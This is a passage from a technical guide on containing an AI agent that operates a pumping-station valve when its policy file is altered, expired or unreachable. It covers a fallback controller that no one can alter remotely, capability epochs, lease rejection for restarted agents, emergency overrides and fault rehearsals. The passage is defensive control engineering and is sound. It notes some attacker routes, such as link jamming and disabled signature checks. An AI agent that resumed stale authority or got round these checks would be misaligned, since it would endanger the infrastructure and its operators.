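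| 5. Keep a log | The station saves the time, the reason, the valve's position and the water level | The storage card may be full, and the halt must go ahead anyway |

The controller interrupts the opening stroke in step 2 because the altered rules may have permitted it. Reversing it at full speed could be worse. When a valve suddenly stops moving water, the pressure in the pipe changes by roughly:

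pressure change = water density × wave speed × change in flow speed

With a typical wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, suddenly stopping water that flows at 1 metre per second changes the pressure by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar, which exceeds the station's limit of 6 bar. In a pipe one kilometre long, the pressure wave takes two seconds to travel there and back, so closing the valve within two seconds counts as sudden. If the controller instead closes the valve from 50 percent open in ten steps, four seconds apart, each step changes the pressure by about 1 bar, assuming that the flow falls in proportion to the opening. The controller should apply the same speed limit to the agent's own commands.

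For step 4, a cheap modem that sends text messages could reach the operator between the regular contacts.

AutonomyOps describes a useful log for step 5. Its runtime keeps an append-only log and flushes each entry to disk immediately. Each entry records the tool, the decision, the reason and the bundle version. If a later check refuses a request that the policy allowed, the runtime logs both decisions under one identifier, so the operator can see which check intervened. The runtime sends errors before routine events and advances its position in the log only after a successful delivery, so an interrupted connection can duplicate entries but not lose them.

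### A level controller that needs no bundle

Meyer and Larmanjat recommend that when an agent loses its connection, it should switch from a large cloud model to a smaller one on the device and keep working. That is reasonable when only the link has failed, but it doesn't help when somebody has altered the policy, because the smaller model would act under the same altered rules.

The pumping station needs a fallback without a model or a policy file. A short program on the valve's own controller is enough:

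```
target = current position
every 4 seconds, while no agent holds a current epoch:
    if the level reading is missing:  target = 10 percent
    else if level > 3.0 m:            target = 30 percent
    else if level < 2.5 m:            target = closed
    else:                             target = min(target, 30 percent)
    move at most 5 points towards the target
```

The gap between 2.5 and 3.0 metres keeps the valve from opening and closing continually. The controller starts this program when the issuing program reports that no agent may use the valve, or when it has received no message from that program for a minute. The controller returns control only to an agent with a higher epoch, so two programs never operate the valve at the same time.

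The fallback may read its own level sensor, move the valve between closed and 30 percent open, and switch on the lamp. It accepts no files or network commands. If it relied on the level reported by the station's computer, malware there could report a false high level and open the valve. If the valve can't drain the worst storm's water at 30 percent, the station also needs an overflow pipe or a mechanical float valve.

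An attacker can trigger the fallback by jamming the link for 25 hours. In a ten-day outage, the fallback would run the valve for almost nine days, so its behaviour has to be acceptable for that long. It should also have its own battery.

A control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suits such a program. It calls for loading the program from hardware-protected read-only media, such as write-once memory. NIST also accepts reprogrammable memory if someone protects it until installation and the hardware then prevents changes. The controller still needs a little writable memory for the epoch number, but nothing in that memory should affect the fallback's limits.

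Making a fallback impossible to alter remotely also stops the operator from sending it a safer limit. If the operator learns that the old pipe can withstand a valve opening of only 20 percent, a new bundle will restrict the agent within hours, but the fallback will keep opening the valve to 30 percent until a technician replaces its memory. The fallback's original limit should therefore be well below what the pipe can withstand, and anyone who tightens the bundle should also check the fallback.

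### What standards and law ask for

In TS 103 645, a technical specification for consumer devices, the European standards body ETSI (2024) says that a device that detects an unauthorised software change should alert its user or administrator and connect only to the networks it needs for the alert. The specification also suggests keeping a known good version on the device so that it can recover without a maintenance visit. For the station, that means keeping a second copy of bundle 42, rather than a copy of bundle 41, on separate storage.

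Under another clause, devices should keep working locally when they lose the network and "recover cleanly" after a power cut. ETSI says this normally means resuming in the same or an improved state. The level controller keeps the valve working locally. An agent that resumed with its old capability would return to the same state as before, which would be unsafe.

The corresponding European standard is EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, which ETSI adopted on 11 September 2024. Its "should" provisions are recommendations, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow one must record a justification. The standard covers home hubs and door locks but excludes devices intended mainly for industry, so it probably doesn't apply to the pumping station.

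NIST has a control called "Fail in Known State", numbered SC-24, with blanks for each organisation to fill in. For the station, it could read:

| Blank in the control | The operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Known state | Valve under the level controller, at most 30 percent open |
| Failures and components | Failed policy check, missing or expired bundle, or crashed enforcement program on the station's computer |
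| Information to preserve | Log, valve position, epoch, sequence number and record of revocations |

NIST asks for the information because it makes restarting easier. The list should leave out the agent's capabilities and pending plans, because saving them would make it easier for the agent to resume the wrong action.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. According to the text published by Danish Standards, a product must protect programs, commands and configuration against unauthorised changes "and report on corruptions". It must also protect its essential functions, including after an incident and against attacks meant to make it unavailable. A policy bundle fits "configuration" quite well, whereas ETSI's clause on tampering mentions only software.

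A device that obeyed altered rules would fail the Act's integrity requirement, and one that stopped all its functions could fail the availability requirement. Stopping the agent while a protected level controller runs the valve seems a good way to meet both, though this is an interpretation of the Act, not official guidance.

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Manufacturers that break the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first of the detailed standards supporting the Act is already out (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*), and the Commission expects more by 30 October 2027.

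The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to older products. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification, counted from when the company becomes aware. If an intruder edited bundle 42 through a flaw in the station's computer, the computer's manufacturer would have to report the incident once it became aware. The operator should therefore have the manufacturer's security contact ready in advance.

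### Bringing the station back

The station should recover in this order:

1. **Find the cause.** The log shows which check failed. The station saves a copy of any altered file before replacing it. If the log suggests malware and not a worn card, a technician reinstalls the computer's software, since replacing the bundle would leave the malware in place.
2. **Restore the time.** The station can't judge whether a bundle has expired until it has a trustworthy time.
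3. **Obtain a valid bundle.** This can be the second copy on the device, a download, or a file on a memory stick.
4. **Test the enforcement point.** It must allow a few requests that bundle 42 permits and refuse a few that it forbids.
5. **Issue new capabilities.** The issuing program raises the epoch, and the operator's server grants a new authorisation. The agent discards its old plans.
6. **Return the valve to the agent.** The level controller hands over once the water is back within its normal range.

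Step 2 is harder without a link, because the station trusts only a signed time message that contains its own random number. A technician can copy the number to a phone, drive to a place with reception, and bring back the server's signed reply. If the reply gives the time as *t*, and the station's timer shows that *T* has passed since it produced the number, then:

t ≤ time now ≤ t + T

After a 40-minute drive, the station can narrow the current time only to a 40-minute range. It should use the later end of that range when it checks expiry.

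AutonomyOps has a setting that turns off its check on the age of signatures, intended for isolated machines with unreliable clocks. It warns that a stolen key can then produce signatures with no time limit. The station's operator should avoid any such setting, because the bundle's expiry limits a freeze attack.

A bundle on a memory stick needs the same ten checks as a download. The station should read one file with a fixed name from the stick and never run any program stored there. If the installed copy of bundle 42 is damaged, the station can accept a clean copy with the same number and content hash.

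After a regional power cut, all 100 stations may try to recover at once. ETSI recommends a random delay before devices reconnect, which keeps them from overloading the server.

### How HearthNet restarts an agent

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home system that never lets a restarted agent resume its old authority. A root agent divides up the user's requests and issues short leases. Manager agents control the lights, speakers and television. A "librarian" agent, which can't issue commands, records what happens in a Git repository, which keeps every version and identifies each one by a hash. Each lease contains the hash of the state on which the root agent based its approval.

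If a manager misses two heartbeats in a row, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and looks up its unfinished work:

| State of the task | What the root agent does |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as done | Closes it |
| Under way, and another manager can do it | Reissues it with a new lease, if the current policy allows |
| Under way, and no other manager can do it | Retries later, at growing intervals, or asks the operator |

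When the crashed manager restarts, it fetches the current state from the repository and includes that version's hash in its first message. If it sends a command based on an older version or with an old lease, the root agent rejects the command. The manager then has to fetch the state again and request a new lease.

In a demonstration with real devices, the researchers restarted a manager, which tried to repeat a command from before the crash. The root agent rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, without rejecting anything valid. Checking a lease almost always took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

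Five trials is a small sample. A system that failed 45 percent of the time would still pass all five about once in 20 attempts. But the check only compares hashes and times, so testing more varied cases would be more useful than repeating the same ones. The test used four agents and about ten devices. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents may crash but are otherwise honest, and they leave replay attacks and compromised agents out of scope. That assumption isn't safe for the station, so its leases need signatures and its valve controller has to check the epoch.

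A task interrupted by a crash may have taken effect even though the confirmation never arrived. Repeating a command to turn off a television is harmless, but repeating one to open a valve "10 percent further" could open it too far. The station's commands should therefore specify a final position, such as 40 percent, and the station should read the valve's actual position before resending any command.

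### A local emergency override

Sometimes a person at the station can't wait for the recovery to finish. Meyer and Larmanjat want operators to be able to halt a rogue agent even without a connection. A large button in the pump house can do that, and it should work without a key or password. Pressing it needlessly does little harm, because the level controller still controls the valve.

Opening the valve further than the level controller allows needs more protection:

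| Question | Rule for the station |
|---|---|
| Who holds it? | Named technicians, each with a smart card that the operator renews every Monday |
| What does it permit? | One movement, up to 60 percent, at the stations named on the card |
| Who moves the valve? | The technician, from the panel; the agent stays halted |
| How long does it last? | One hour on the controller's own timer, or until the movement is complete |
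| What happens afterwards? | The level controller takes over again, and the station reports the card's number at the next contact |

The override gives authority to the technician rather than the agent, because the agent itself may be faulty. It also keeps the 60 percent cap, because the pipe's physical limits are the same in an emergency.

Weekly renewal limits how long a stolen card works, but a station that has lost the correct time can't check whether a card has expired. The card's chip can also count its uses and stop working after three until the operator renews it. If the electronics fail completely, the technician can still turn the valve by hand.

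### Rehearsing the failures

The operator can rehearse most failures on the test station at its office, using a spare valve with no water behind it. Each test should also include a permitted request, such as opening the valve to 40 percent, made when the agent should be able to make it.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected behaviour | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Change 60 to 100 in the installed data file | The next check halts the agent, saves the edit and raises an alarm | A request for 80 percent succeeds, or the station repairs the file without reporting it |
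| Old bundle | Offer the genuine bundle 41 | The station refuses it, keeps bundle 42 and reports the reason | The stored number falls to 41, or the agent stops |
| Wrong clock | Set the displayed date back a year, then forward a year | Decisions don't change | An expired bundle loads, or the station stays halted after somebody corrects the date |
| Revoked key | Sign a bundle with a withdrawn key, once under its own name and once under the current key's name | The station refuses both and keeps bundle 42 | It accepts the bundle with the false key name |
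| Power cut during the switch | Cut the power at random moments while the station replaces bundle 41 | It restarts with one complete bundle, and the agent has to obtain a new capability | Bundle 41 is in force but the stored number is 42, or an old capability still works |
| Enforcement program killed | Stop the program while the valve is moving | No new command gets through, and the level controller takes over within about a minute | The valve obeys the agent directly, or stays still while the water rises |
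| Link lost for ten days | Disconnect the antenna | The limit falls to 30 percent after 13 hours, and the level controller takes over after 25 | A larger opening succeeds after 13 hours, the log fills the card, or old commands run when the link returns |

The power cuts need many repetitions because the result depends on exactly when the power goes out. A relay can cut the power automatically, and at two minutes per restart, 300 cuts take ten hours. A station that failed in 1 percent of cuts would pass all 300 only about one time in 20.

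The operator can shorten the ten-day test by speeding up the test station's timer, but should run it at full length at least once. A fast run may not fill the log, drain the battery or reveal how far the clock drifts.

Some faults appear only at the real site, such as a stuck float or a lamp that nobody can see from the road. During a routine visit, a technician can test the level controller by halting the agent and raising the float by hand. At least one unannounced test alarm a year should also go to the on-call engineer at night, to check whether anyone responds.
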